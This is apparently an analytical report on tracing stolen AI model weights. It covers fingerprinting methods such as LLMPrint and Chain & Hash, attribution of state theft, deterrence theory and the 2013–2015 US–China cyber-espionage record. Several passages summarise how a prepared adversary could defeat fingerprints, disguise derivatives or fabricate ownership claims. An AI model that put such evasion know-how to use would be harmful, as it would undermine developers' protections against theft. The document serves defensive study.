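If a state offers only an API, testers have to work from the model's answers. General style is poor evidence of lineage, since even unrelated models write alike when trained on much the same internet text. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a method that looks for arbitrary tendencies instead.

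The testers ask the original model to output a random word and add a string of text to the request. A computer search adjusts that string until the model is almost evenly split between two chosen words, with a slight preference for one. That preference arises by chance from the model's exact weights, so a fine-tuned copy will usually share it, while an unrelated model would share it only by chance. The search also keeps every other word unlikely, so that a small change to the model doesn't lead it to output a third word.

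About 300 of these prompts make up the fingerprint. The tester runs them on the suspect model, notes which word of each pair it favours, and counts the agreements with the original. If unrelated models chose at random, they would agree on 150 of the 300 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. A threshold three standard deviations above that average would be about 176. Real models may agree more often than chance because their training data overlap. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the average agreement *μ* and its standard deviation *σ* on models known to be unrelated, and set the threshold at *μ* + *zσ*, where a larger *z* makes the test stricter.

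The experiments covered five original models and nearly 700 derivatives. When the API returned the probability of each word, the test caught 90% to 97% of the derivatives with further training, depending on the original model, and 88% to 96% of the compressed ones. When the API returned only text, the test caught 87% to 96% of those with further training and 81% to 98% of the compressed ones. The false alarm rate never exceeded 1.5%. Most of the derivatives it missed had become much less capable in general, so they would have been less useful to a thief.

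The low false-alarm rate offers limited reassurance because the hundreds of comparisons involve only a handful of independent model families. The "unrelated" models in these trials were all derivatives of the other four originals. Even at a 1.5% rate, an agency that screened 200 foreign models, one of them derived from stolen weights, should expect about three false alarms and a 90% chance of catching the real derivative. A flagged model would then have less than a one in four chance of being that derivative. LLMPrint makes sense for choosing which models to investigate, but an accusation would need more evidence.

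### Fingerprints planted before a theft

A developer can also prepare for theft by training secret answers into its model. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) describes a way to do this that makes it hard to fabricate a match afterwards.

The developer writes ten unusual questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". It then runs each question, along with the full lists of questions and answers, through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string of apparently random digits. The last part of that string is a number from 0 to 255, which determines the answer to that question. The developer fine-tunes the model until it reliably gives the chosen answers. To claim a suspect model later, the developer reveals the questions and the list, and anyone can recompute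 the hashes and ask the suspect model the questions.

A suspect model passes the test if it gives the required answer to at least two of the ten questions. An unmarked model gives the required answer to a question less than once in 1,000 tries, so its chance of passing is at most about 1 in 22,000. A marked model that gives the required answer to each question 90% of the time will almost always pass.

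The hash prevents an accuser from collecting a suspect's answers and then choosing questions to fit them, because changing one question changes the required answers to all ten. It doesn't prevent an accuser from preparing tens of thousands of question sets and publishing the one that happened to work. A developer could address this by giving a third party a sealed copy of its questions before deploying the model.

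The marks survived many common changes to a model. Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned marked versions of Llama 3 8B and could nearly always get two correct answers within 35 attempts, although one combination of fine-tuning and added instructions took 270. Compressing the weights made very little difference. The largest model they marked had 13 billion weights. A mark can't help identify a model that was stolen before its developer added one. If a developer gave each partner a differently marked copy, it might also learn which copy had leaked.

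Planted questions could also help identify proxies that pass questions on to the original model. If a suspect service gives the secret answers, the developer can check whether its own servers received the same odd questions at that moment. If they did, the service is probably a proxy. If they didn't, and the developer's records are complete, somebody else is probably running a copy.

### What a state's model would let testers do

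The methods differ most in what they require from the suspect model.

| Test | What the tester needs | Public API | App or other product | Exported, leaked or captured copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF or GhostSpec | The suspect's weights | No | Only if the weights are on the device and testers can extract them | Yes |
| LLMPrint with probabilities | About 300 prompts, with the probabilities of the first word | Only if the operator reveals probabilities | Very unlikely | Yes |
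| LLMPrint with text only | About 30,000 queries (300 prompts, 100 times each) | Yes, if the operator allows that many | Hardly practical | Yes |
| Chain & Hash | A mark planted before the theft, and often as few as ten questions | Yes | Often, unless other software alters the answers | Yes |

Hu and colleagues needed 14 seconds to check a model on one graphics card with word probabilities, and 28 minutes without them. Using only the top 20 probabilities gave almost the same results. But whoever runs a state's model can turn off probabilities in its API. The operator can also limit the number of questions per account, which would make asking 30,000 of them slow and conspicuous.

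Products usually give a model hidden instructions that change its responses. Chain & Hash still works fairly well under such instructions because its training includes many of them. When Russinovich and colleagues told marked models to answer like a pirate or to discuss only the weather, the version with questions made of random tokens still worked more than 99% of the time, though questions in ordinary English were less reliable.

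With a full copy of the weights, testers can run every test in the table, and they can keep the copy to test again years later with better methods. A state can check a model against existing tests before publishing it, but not against tests invented later. This is probably the best argument that lineage testing could deter open release.

### Comparing the methods

Zhang, Wang and Hu, each with their own colleagues, found that their methods outperformed older ones. The older methods often did badly. In Hu's comparison, one flagged at least half of the unrelated models as derivatives. But these comparisons may favor the new methods, because researchers know best how to set up their own test and choose which models to try it on.

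*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024; AAAI 2025) compares published fingerprinting schemes for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, with a very simple test of its own. The test takes pictures that the original model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. It did about as well as the best published schemes on two established benchmarks, and better on one set of flower pictures.

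The reason it works can be put in numbers. Suppose that the original and an unrelated suspect are each right 90% of the time and disagree on 15% of all pictures. A random picture would then distinguish them only 15% of the time. Godinot and colleagues show that for a picture the original gets wrong, the chance is at least

(*δ* − (1 − *α*′)) / (1 − *α*)

where *δ* is the rate of disagreement, *α* the original's accuracy and *α*′ the suspect's. Here that is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10, or 50%. An exact copy makes the same mistake every time, while an unrelated model would match on ten such pictures in a row less than once in 1,000 tries.

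Godinot and colleagues concluded that the field needs harder benchmarks. If a simple test does as well as the elaborate ones, the usual examples may be too easy to show which method is better. Their results don't transfer directly to language models, which write open-ended text instead of picking from a fixed list of categories. But the warning probably still applies, because researchers tend to test language-model fingerprints on the same few families of small open models, where the relationships between models are already documented.

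Some tests also depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Zhang and colleagues examined an older method called REEF, which compares the internal activity of two models as they process a set of texts. REEF scored the similarity of Llama 2 7B and one unrelated model at 0.23 with one set of texts and 0.68 with another. For a different method, they deliberately chose inputs that raised the apparent similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95%. An accused state could fairly ask who picked the inputs. SELF avoids this problem because it uses no inputs.

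### When the other side is a state

Most of the derivatives in these studies came from public websites. Their makers wanted a better chatbot or a smaller file and had no reason to hide the parent model. These results therefore show how often a test still works after ordinary modification. A state that had stolen weights would want the test to fail and could assign skilled engineers to defeating it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a prepared adversary could defeat most of the ten query-based schemes they examined, including Chain & Hash, while keeping the model useful.

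The adversary also chooses which models to release. If a state's engineers run the published tests before launch and hold back any model the tests flag as a derivative, the only derivatives they release will be ones those tests miss. A detection rate measured on a random sample of derivatives doesn't apply to the released ones.

Tests that read a model's weights look harder to evade. When Zhang and colleagues tried to disguise a derivative of Llama 2 from SELF, one such test, the model's performance collapsed while its distance from the original was still under 17. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with GhostSpec and a model of about a billion weights. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the test's designers carried out the attacks themselves, on small models and with modest resources. A state could spend far more on further training, although that would reduce the money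 it saved by stealing the model.

In the six-step example in the first section, the test had a 95% chance of producing a convincing match. That is plausible if investigators have the weights and the thief has done nothing unusual. If they have only API access and the thief expected a test, 40% might be closer, though nobody has measured it. With the other invented figures unchanged, the chance of a costly response falls from about 17% to 7%, and the penalty has to be about 14 times the value of the model to deter theft.

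### Similar answers without shared weights

Distillation weakens the evidence because the new model inherits no weights from the old one. A test that reads weights identifies the model whose weights the developer started from, not the one that supplied the training answers. FuseLLM-7B, for example, started from the weights of Llama 2 7B and also learned from the outputs of two other models, OpenLlama2 and MPT. Zhang and colleagues measured its distance from Llama 2 as 0.4, but its distances from the other two as 56 and 45, well above the threshold of 24. Similarly, the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into small models built on Qwen and Llama models, and SELF links the small models to the Qwen and Llama models. A state that distilled a stolen model into weights of its own would correctly pass such a test, since those weights would not come from the stolen model.

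A test based only on a model's answers may detect the resemblance but can't easily show what caused it. In *Models don't have passports*, a study by the American network company Cisco and the firm VAIL, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence. They looked at NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some built on Qwen weights, some on Llama weights, and some on NVIDIA's own. For each one, they found its closest neighbours in a large catalogue of models and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family.

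| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Share of Qwen among nearest neighbours, by weights | Share of Qwen among nearest neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of Qwen in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order NVIDIA's documents suggest, but they disagree about the models with NVIDIA's own weights. Those models' weights are no closer to Qwen's than those of a random model in the catalogue, but their behaviour is noticeably closer. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference, though Chang and colleagues say they can't rule out other causes, including differences between the two catalogues.

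Under the Cisco study's standard, similarity of either kind can support a claim about a model's origins but doesn't prove it. Labeling one model as derived from another requires official documents naming the parent model, verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative analysis by a third party. A state that had stolen a model would be unlikely to publish such documents, so investigators would need the weights and a third party trusted outside their own government.

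A state that offers only an API can therefore still explain a match as distillation. A planted fingerprint would make that explanation less convincing, because a developer who collected ordinary answers probably never asked the secret questions that reveal it. But Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether marks of this general kind survive distillation, so a fingerprint match can't yet safely rule it out.

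### A leak that outsiders recognised

In 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Outsiders recognised it as the work of Mistral, a French AI company, and Mistral later confirmed this. According to Nasery and colleagues, it was an internal model that Mistral had shared privately for early access. The fact that Mistral had shared it may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still said there was no confirmed case of weight theft.

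This case is about as easy as a lineage test can get. The whole model was public, so anyone could run it for as long as they liked, and Mistral was willing to settle the question. If Mistral had kept quiet, outsiders would have had a strong suspicion but no original weights to check it against. A company that has lost a much more valuable model to a foreign intelligence service may have reasons to keep quiet, including its customers, its share price and its government's wishes.

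In another case from the same year, developers built a model called Llama3-V from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without giving credit. Members of the public compared the two models' answers, and the resulting criticism led to Llama3-V's withdrawal. The developers had put their names to the model, so people knew whom to criticise. By contrast, the account that uploaded miqu-1-70b was still anonymous after Mistral confirmed what the model was.

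## From a matching model to a responsible state

Even a correct match doesn't prove wrongdoing. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing code, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer found out within hours by intercepting the software's traffic and reading the model's name in it (VentureBeat, *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*). Cursor then confirmed the model's origin (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). But Moonshot replied by congratulating Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

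### What a match leaves open

Suppose a contractor in state B breaks into an American developer's network, copies the weights of a closed model and sells them to a company in state A. The company then publishes a model that a lineage test links to the original. Investigators start with only the match, and they need different evidence to establish each of the other facts.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | True answer in the example |
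|---|---|---|
| Which model came first? | Dated training records and saved versions | The American one |
| How did the weights leave the developer? | Intrusion records, access logs, licences, lists of partners | Someone copied them over the network |
| Who took them? | The intruder's tools and servers, intercepted messages, informants | A contractor in B |
| Did B's government order the theft, know of it or tolerate it? | Instructions and payments to the contractor, intercepted messages, informants, B's reaction to a warning | The match can't show this |
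| How did the company in A get the weights? | Payment records, emails, former staff | It bought them |
| Did A's government have a part in it? | Funding, instructions, intercepted messages | The match can't show this either |

Similarity alone doesn't show which model is the parent, so even the first question can require more evidence than the test provides. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes to infer the direction from training data. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the texts it is trained on, and a child should inherit that increase from its parent. In the example, the developer's own records would probably show more easily which model came first.

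The developer can usually say whether it licensed the weights to anyone, but ruling out a leak is harder. An employee or business partner who has permission to read the files and copies them leaves no sign of a break-in, and the company in A may honestly believe that the seller had the right to sell them.

Eichensehr (2020) writes in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* that investigators have become much better at tracing an attack to a machine or internet address, but that attributing it to individuals, and especially to the states that direct them, remains complicated. In 1998 the American defence department discovered intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and the department at first blamed Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco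 and Israel. Likewise, finding a stolen model in state A identifies one place the model passed through, which may not be the state responsible for the theft.

B's government might have ordered the theft, known about it, or merely left the contractor alone. Written instructions or a payment tied to the job would be good evidence of an order. Knowledge is harder to prove, and the proof may depend on a single intercepted conversation. Giving B a private warning that names the contractor, then seeing whether the police act, can test for toleration. That takes months, and B may claim that it investigated and found nothing.

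These distinctions can decide a legal case. Eichensehr notes that under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. A contractor who sold the weights to a private company for his own profit might not meet that definition, and comparing the models could not show what he intended or knew.

A state's role is harder to establish because models stolen by states are less likely to surface. A government that wants to use stolen weights secretly has strong reason to keep them hidden, whereas a criminal who wants money has to show them to somebody. If states and criminals each steal five models, and one of the states' models surfaces but four of the criminals' do, only one in five matches leads back to a state, even though states committed half the thefts. These numbers are invented, but the real effect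 probably runs in the same direction. In the example of A and B, the sale to a company in A is even weak evidence that B's intelligence service was not in control, since the service probably would not want its stolen model published.

In the six-step example in the first section, investigators had a 70% chance of attributing a matched model to a state. If they must show how the weights left, find who took them, and tie that person to a government, with an 80% chance of success at each stage they reach, their overall chance is only 51%. With the other figures unchanged, the penalty must be about eight times the value of the model instead of six.

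### Punishing only the guilty

Multiplying the penalty by the chance of correct attribution treats each thief separately. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of cyber conflict in which several attackers affect one another and face one defender, who wants to punish only the guilty.

First, at most one attacker randomly gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence about whether an attack took place and who was behind it. The signal can be wrong in three ways.

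- In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. Iran spent more than a year blaming faulty parts, incompetence and sabotage for the damage that the Stuxnet worm was doing to its centrifuges.
- In a misidentification, the evidence points to the wrong attacker, as it did in 1998.
- In a false alarm, there was no attack. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian attempt on its voter database, which was in fact a test that the party's Michigan branch had paid for.

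The defender gains *y* from punishing a guilty attacker, and pays a cost of 1 for punishing an innocent one, less the same gain *y*. It therefore punishes a suspect when

*y* > 1 − *β*

where *β* is the probability, given the evidence, that the suspect did it. A defender with *y* = 0.25 has to be more than 75% sure.

Punishment also lowers an attacker's payoff by 1, and each attacker knows the value *x* of its own attack. It attacks if *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of punishment, so an attacker that would be blamed anyway has less to lose by attacking.

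The attackers are connected through *β*. If there are two of them and false alarms are impossible, the probability that the first is guilty is

*β*₁ = *a*₁*q*₁ / (*a*₁*q*₁ + *a*₂*q*₂)

where *a* is how often each attacks when it can, and *q* is how often its attacks produce this particular evidence. Take a piece of evidence that either attacker is equally likely to leave. If both attack 20% of the time, each is a 50% suspect. If the first starts attacking 60% of the time, the second becomes only a 25% suspect without having changed its behaviour at all. The defender is then less likely to punish the second attacker, which can afford to attack more. Baliga and colleagues prove that when any one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they generally attack more.

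An attacker can also encourage the mistake. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, a mimic prefers to imitate states that are already aggressive and states whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against them is especially believable. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), a short version for policymakers, opens with the theft of fighter-jet plans from a defence contractor. The intrusion appears to come from China, though others could easily have made it look that way. A thief of model weights could do the same by attacking through Chinese servers, and could go further by letting a copy reach a Chinese company.

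### When more detection means less deterrence

Baliga and colleagues identify four changes that always help deterrence, or at least never harm it:

1. detecting more attacks, if the defender always identifies the newly detected attackers correctly;
2. missing an attack altogether instead of blaming the wrong attacker for it;
3. having fewer false alarms;
4. detecting more attacks of every kind, if the new cases are as easy to attribute as the old ones.

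Detecting more attacks can backfire when the new cases are especially hard to attribute. In one example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. In any period, Israel can attack, Saudi Arabia can attack, or neither can, each with a one-third chance. Iran has to be more than 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates.

At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the evidence from the rest points to Israel. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, while another third produce evidence pointing to Israel and the final third produce evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia. Israel attacks 80% of the time when it can, and Saudi Arabia 50%. When the evidence points to Israel, there is a 76% chance (16 in 21) that Israel attacked, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. The evidence points to Saudi Arabia only when Saudi Arabia attacked.

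Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now appear to come from Saudi Arabia, and deterrence collapses in three steps.

1. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is now right only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks whenever it can.
3. Some of these extra Saudi attacks look Israeli. Evidence pointing to Israel is now right only 62% of the time, so Iran stops acting on that too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

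The chance of an attack in any period rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

The same thing could happen with lineage tests, with B in Israel's place and A in Saudi Arabia's. Without the tests, the American government misses some of B's thefts, and every stolen model it finds at a company in A was stolen by A. The tests reveal the thefts by B that it had missed, but through copies that B's contractors sold to companies in A. A stolen model in A is then no longer good evidence that A stole it, so the government stops punishing A when it finds one, and A has less reason not to steal.

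The collapse in the example depends on its numbers, because Iran's confidence in the evidence against Israel began only one percentage point above what it needed. A defender with a wider margin would have been less vulnerable. The example shows that better detection can weaken deterrence, but not how often it would.

Still, lineage detection looks like the risky kind of improvement. A developer that notices a break-in already knows about the theft and may have the intruder's tools and network addresses. Lineage tests reveal new thefts only when nobody noticed the break-in, and by the time a derivative appears, the access logs may be gone. These thefts will tend to be harder to attribute than the ones developers already detect, so the fourth condition on the list probably fails.

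A match gives investigators some help in identifying the thief. If it points to one saved version of the model, the theft must have happened after that version existed, and only certain people and machines will have had access to it. Giving each partner a separately marked copy would narrow the search further. Lineage tests can also clear innocent companies. A company whose model merely sounds like Claude can let outsiders compare the weights, and finding no link would remove a false alarm. Under the third condition, that strengthens deterrence against everyone else.

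A planted fingerprint could also encourage theft. Baliga and colleagues imagine that American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack with the snippet is certainly North Korean, but North Korea now looks less likely to be behind an attack without it, because the missing snippet counts as evidence of its innocence. In their numerical example, the snippet appears in only a quarter of attacks, and North Korea attacks a third of the time, up from a quarter before the discovery. Similarly, if governments come to expect a secret mark in a model's weights, a thief who has removed it may be safer than if no developer had ever used marks.

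The analysis assumes that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. A government that improved its tests in secret would avoid these side effects, but the tests couldn't deter anyone who hadn't heard of them. The analysis also assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it were sure of the culprit. That is doubtful for espionage, since most governments practise it themselves.

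One proposal would avoid having to prove a state's involvement by holding governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory. The equivalent for stolen models would be to punish any country where a derivative turns up. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender gains by committing in advance to harsher retaliation, but mainly after the clearest evidence, and that it may do best to retaliate less when the evidence is ambiguous. A stolen model's appearance in a country is ambiguous evidence, and retaliating on that basis alone could punish one country for another's theft.

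### Accusations based on secret evidence

Investigators who know which state was responsible may still be unable to convince anyone else. Egloff's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* distinguishes sense-making, which is establishing what happened, from meaning-making, which is trying to influence how others see it. Intelligence agencies do much of the sense-making in secret. When a government then makes a public accusation, it usually withholds the evidence to protect its sources, and the accused can exploit the lack of public evidence.

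*Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (Egloff, 2020) examines the public disputes that followed three accusations. In one, the FBI blamed North Korea in December 2014 for an attack on Sony Pictures, citing similarities with earlier North Korean malware but giving few details. Several security specialists doubted it. In January the FBI's director added that the hackers had at times forgotten to hide their real internet addresses, and the doubters disputed that too. Egloff concludes that releasing some of the evidence weakened the accusation, because critics could find other explanations for it. But he also quotes a security expert who thought these critics distrusted the government so deeply that nothing would have persuaded them, so it isn't clear that releasing more would have made things worse.

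An accused state may also invent a false culprit. In June 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence for intrusions at the Democratic National Committee. A day later Russian military intelligence invented a hacker called Guccifer 2.0, who claimed responsibility and published documents as proof. The American government didn't officially accuse Russia until October. A state caught with stolen weights could invent an anonymous leaker and say its company had downloaded the model like anyone else.

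Governments had partly adapted by the time of NotPetya, a destructive worm that hit Ukraine and then much of the world in June 2017. Ukraine accused Russia, which denied it. In February 2018, the United States, Britain and three close intelligence allies issued coordinated statements, although Canada blamed only actors in Russia, and New Zealand joined the condemnation without having made its own assessment. Acting together still put the reputation of several intelligence services behind the claim, which partly made up for the evidence the governments were withholding. This works best with audiences that already trust those services.

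Public doubt protects a thief by making a damaging response harder to organise. The United States could impose sanctions on its own whatever others believed, but it would need to persuade its allies before they joined in. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* argues that publishing information has a political effect only when people collectively accept that something has been exposed.

### Can outsiders repeat the test?

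Someone who doesn't trust the accuser can in principle rerun a lineage test, which isn't possible with an intercepted phone call. Eichensehr argues that international law should require public accusations to include enough evidence for others to check or corroborate them. A lineage test could meet that standard for the claim that one model was derived from another. Egloff would like universities to check governments' claims, and they could run a lineage test without access to any intelligence.

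Whether outsiders can check a match depends on their access to the reference model, the one allegedly stolen. If its weights are public, anyone can compare them with the suspect model's. If the developer sells access to it, outsiders can at least prompt both models. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) needs only a modest number of prompts and, like LLMPrint, uses unrelated models as a baseline. A sceptic can repeat the test with different prompts and a different baseline. But the developer can change or withdraw its model at any time, and outsiders then have to trust its claim that an archived copy is the original.

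If the developer never released the model, outsiders depend entirely on the developer to supply the original for comparison. Some of the most valuable targets are unreleased, including models still in development. A dishonest accuser could download the suspect's published weights, train them a little further and present the result as its own stolen original. The two would match very well because the accuser's model derives from the suspect's.

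A developer can guard against suspicion that it altered or fabricated its reference model by depositing a cryptographic hash of the weights with a third party before any dispute. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it lets an examiner confirm later that the developer hasn't changed them. The deposit date shows that the reference model existed before the suspect model's release.

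An early registration date isn't enough to prove ownership when a test relies on chosen questions. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) finds that most schemes for settling who owns a model focus more on dishonest suspects than on dishonest accusers. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how an accuser could make a false claim. The accuser devises test inputs that independently trained models will also pass, registers them with a trusted third party, and waits for a competitor to release a model. Because the registration predates the competitor's model, the timestamp supports the false claim. Chain & Hash makes this harder because a hash determines the answers. A test that reads the weights is safer still if the developer has deposited a hash of the complete model, since nobody could have prepared weights to match a model that didn't yet exist.

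Someone still has to examine the reference weights, and a developer that has just lost them to a foreign government will be reluctant to show them to anyone else. It might admit a few experts from a neutral country to a secure room on its own premises. The accused state would probably object that its own experts were excluded, but the developer would certainly not invite them. Publishing only a SELF fingerprint, a few thousand numbers, would keep the weights private, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the numbers came from the real model.

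With a dated deposit and examiners whom other governments trust, outsiders can check the match well enough to settle where the model came from. In the example, the company in A could then no longer deny its model's origin. It could still say that it bought the weights in good faith, and B could still say that the contractor acted alone. Rebutting either claim requires payment records, informants or intercepted messages, which governments are no more willing to publish in a case about AI than they were in the Sony case.

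## Whether naming the culprit has deterred state cyber espionage

Even if investigators trace a stolen model to a government and most other governments believe them, that government has no reason to hold back next time unless exposure harms it. Too little is publicly known about weight theft to test this, and the closest comparison is China's hacking of American companies for their trade secrets. Between February 2013 and September 2015, the culprits faced public exposure, criminal charges and a threat of sanctions, and then the Chinese president promised that his government would not conduct such hacking. The hacking fell steeply, but mostly before the promise.

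### From a security firm's report to a presidential promise

In a report published on 18 February 2013, the American security firm Mandiant blamed years of theft from companies on Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Mandiant called the hackers APT1, after "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled intruder who stays in a network for months or years. It also traced some of the intrusions to individual officers, according to *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022), a doctoral dissertation on American indictments of foreign hackers. China's foreign ministry called the accusation irresponsible, while the heads of both congressional intelligence committees said it matched what they knew.

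Public exposure of Chinese hacking gave the United States an opening to confront China. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reports that the momentum faded quickly when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American spying. President Obama still raised the hacking with President Xi three times between June 2013 and March 2014.

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the unit with stealing secrets from companies including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. These were the first US charges against another government's personnel for hacking for commercial gain. The officers were in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so a trial was very unlikely, and none of them was ever jailed. A month after the indictment, Canadian police arrested and jailed Su Bin, a Chinese aerospace businessman who had helped military hackers find files on American military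 aircraft. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) cites later reporting that Chinese officials took this little-noticed arrest more seriously than the indictment.

Obama then turned to economic pressure. In April 2015 he signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks. By late August the press was reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, which would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, due in September. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Cyber Threat to the Nation’s Water Supply* reports that China also arrested several hackers from a list the Americans had supplied.

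On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Xi was the first Chinese leader to accept the American distinction between hacking for commerce and hacking for national security. China soon made similar agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada, and the G20 countries adopted almost the same wording in November.

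### What FireEye counted

To find out whether the promise had changed anything, FireEye went back over nearly three and a half years of its own records. They came from its investigations of break-ins, the networks it monitored for clients and the sensors in its products. It counted a compromise whenever an intruder had successfully entered a victim's network from outside, and it found 262 of them, the work of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. Of these compromises, 182 were in American networks and 80 were in 25 other countries. (One of the 80 victims was a private Chinese conglomerate.)

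FireEye published the monthly totals only as a chart. Nguyen read most of the following figures off it, and the February 2013 figure comes from Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

| Month | Active compromises | What happened that month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Mandiant published its report on APT1 |
| December 2013 | 55 | |
| April 2014 | 72 | |
| May 2014 | 57 | The Justice Department charged five PLA officers |
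| June 2014 | 54 | Canadian police arrested Su Bin |
| September 2015 | 10 | Obama and Xi announced their agreement |
| May 2016 | 3 | |

On these figures, the number of active compromises had fallen by 62 from its peak by the time of the agreement, which was 90% of the total drop of 69. FireEye concluded that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. A 2017 article in The Cipher Brief, written from FireEye's perspective, gives somewhat different numbers, with about two dozen operations still running around the time of the agreement. It also places most of the decline before the agreement, which it says "locked in a trend".

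In the chart, FireEye must have counted a long intrusion again in each month that it lasted, because the monthly figures from December 2013 to June 2014 add up to 415, more than the 262 compromises in the whole data set. The line can therefore fall because hackers broke into fewer networks or because defenders removed them sooner. The chart also understates the last few months, including the figure of 3 for May 2016, because a report published in June 2016 couldn't include break-ins that nobody had yet noticed. That problem can't explain a decline that began two years earlier.

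FireEye had data only from its customers and sensors, and it acknowledged that its coverage varied by region. Its attributions were also judgements, based on evidence such as the language settings in malware, the intruders' working hours and the kinds of data they sought, and it said it never had a "smoking gun". Still, a fall from 72 to somewhere near 3 is too large to be explained by changes in FireEye's customer base that year.

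### Why the hacking fell

Exposure on its own seems to have done very little. Two months after the APT1 report, a Mandiant representative said there had been "no change" in Chinese attacks on American companies, and a year later the number of active compromises was higher than before. When publicity did affect hackers, it tended to change their methods. FireEye describes a group that had relied on the same tools since 2009. In late 2014 a published report exposed one of its favourite tools, and the group developed replacements that were harder to detect.

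Nguyen thinks the indictment caused the decline. She points out that Mandiant had already published much of the same evidence and Obama had already complained to Xi in person, yet the count kept rising until the month the Justice Department brought charges. It then fell from 72 to 57, and the long decline followed. In her view, the word "criminal" damaged China's standing in a way that a company's report or a diplomatic complaint could not.

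The comparison is reasonable, but the monthly figures don't support such an exact date. The 57 compromises in May were about as many as in the previous winter, when FireEye counted 55 in December, 59 in January and 56 in February. April was the unusual month. The charges also came on 19 May, and the chart appears to count every intrusion that was active at any point in a month. If it does, hackers who stopped on 20 May would still be included in May's total, and the drop would first appear in June. The June figure was 54, only three lower. The indictment may well have contributed to the decline over the following year, but other events in 2014 may have too.

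The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline. According to the Cipher Brief article, the number of operations fell from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, before Obama signed the order that made sanctions possible. The threat is much more likely to have produced Meng's trip, the arrests and the promise itself, which all came within weeks of the press reports. FireEye also saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, and China may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Chua (2017) compared FireEye's data with other companies' records and with Hackmageddon, a public list of cyberattacks. He found that the agreement was probably no "watershed moment" but did speed up the decline.

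Other explanations concern changes within China rather than American pressure. Xi began a campaign against corruption soon after he took power, and Chinese military hackers were well known for taking private work on the side. Some of the groups that stole from American companies also stole from Chinese ones. At the same time, Xi was centralizing control of the military's scattered hacking units, and on 31 December 2015 he put them in a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. According to the Cipher Brief article, China agreed to stop doing things it no longer wanted to do.

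The timing does not fit neatly here either. Nguyen points out that the anti-corruption campaign was already under way while the hacking was still increasing, and the new branch appeared when the decline was nearly over. But an army can start disciplining its hackers well before it formally reorganises, and FireEye lists several steps towards central control in 2014.

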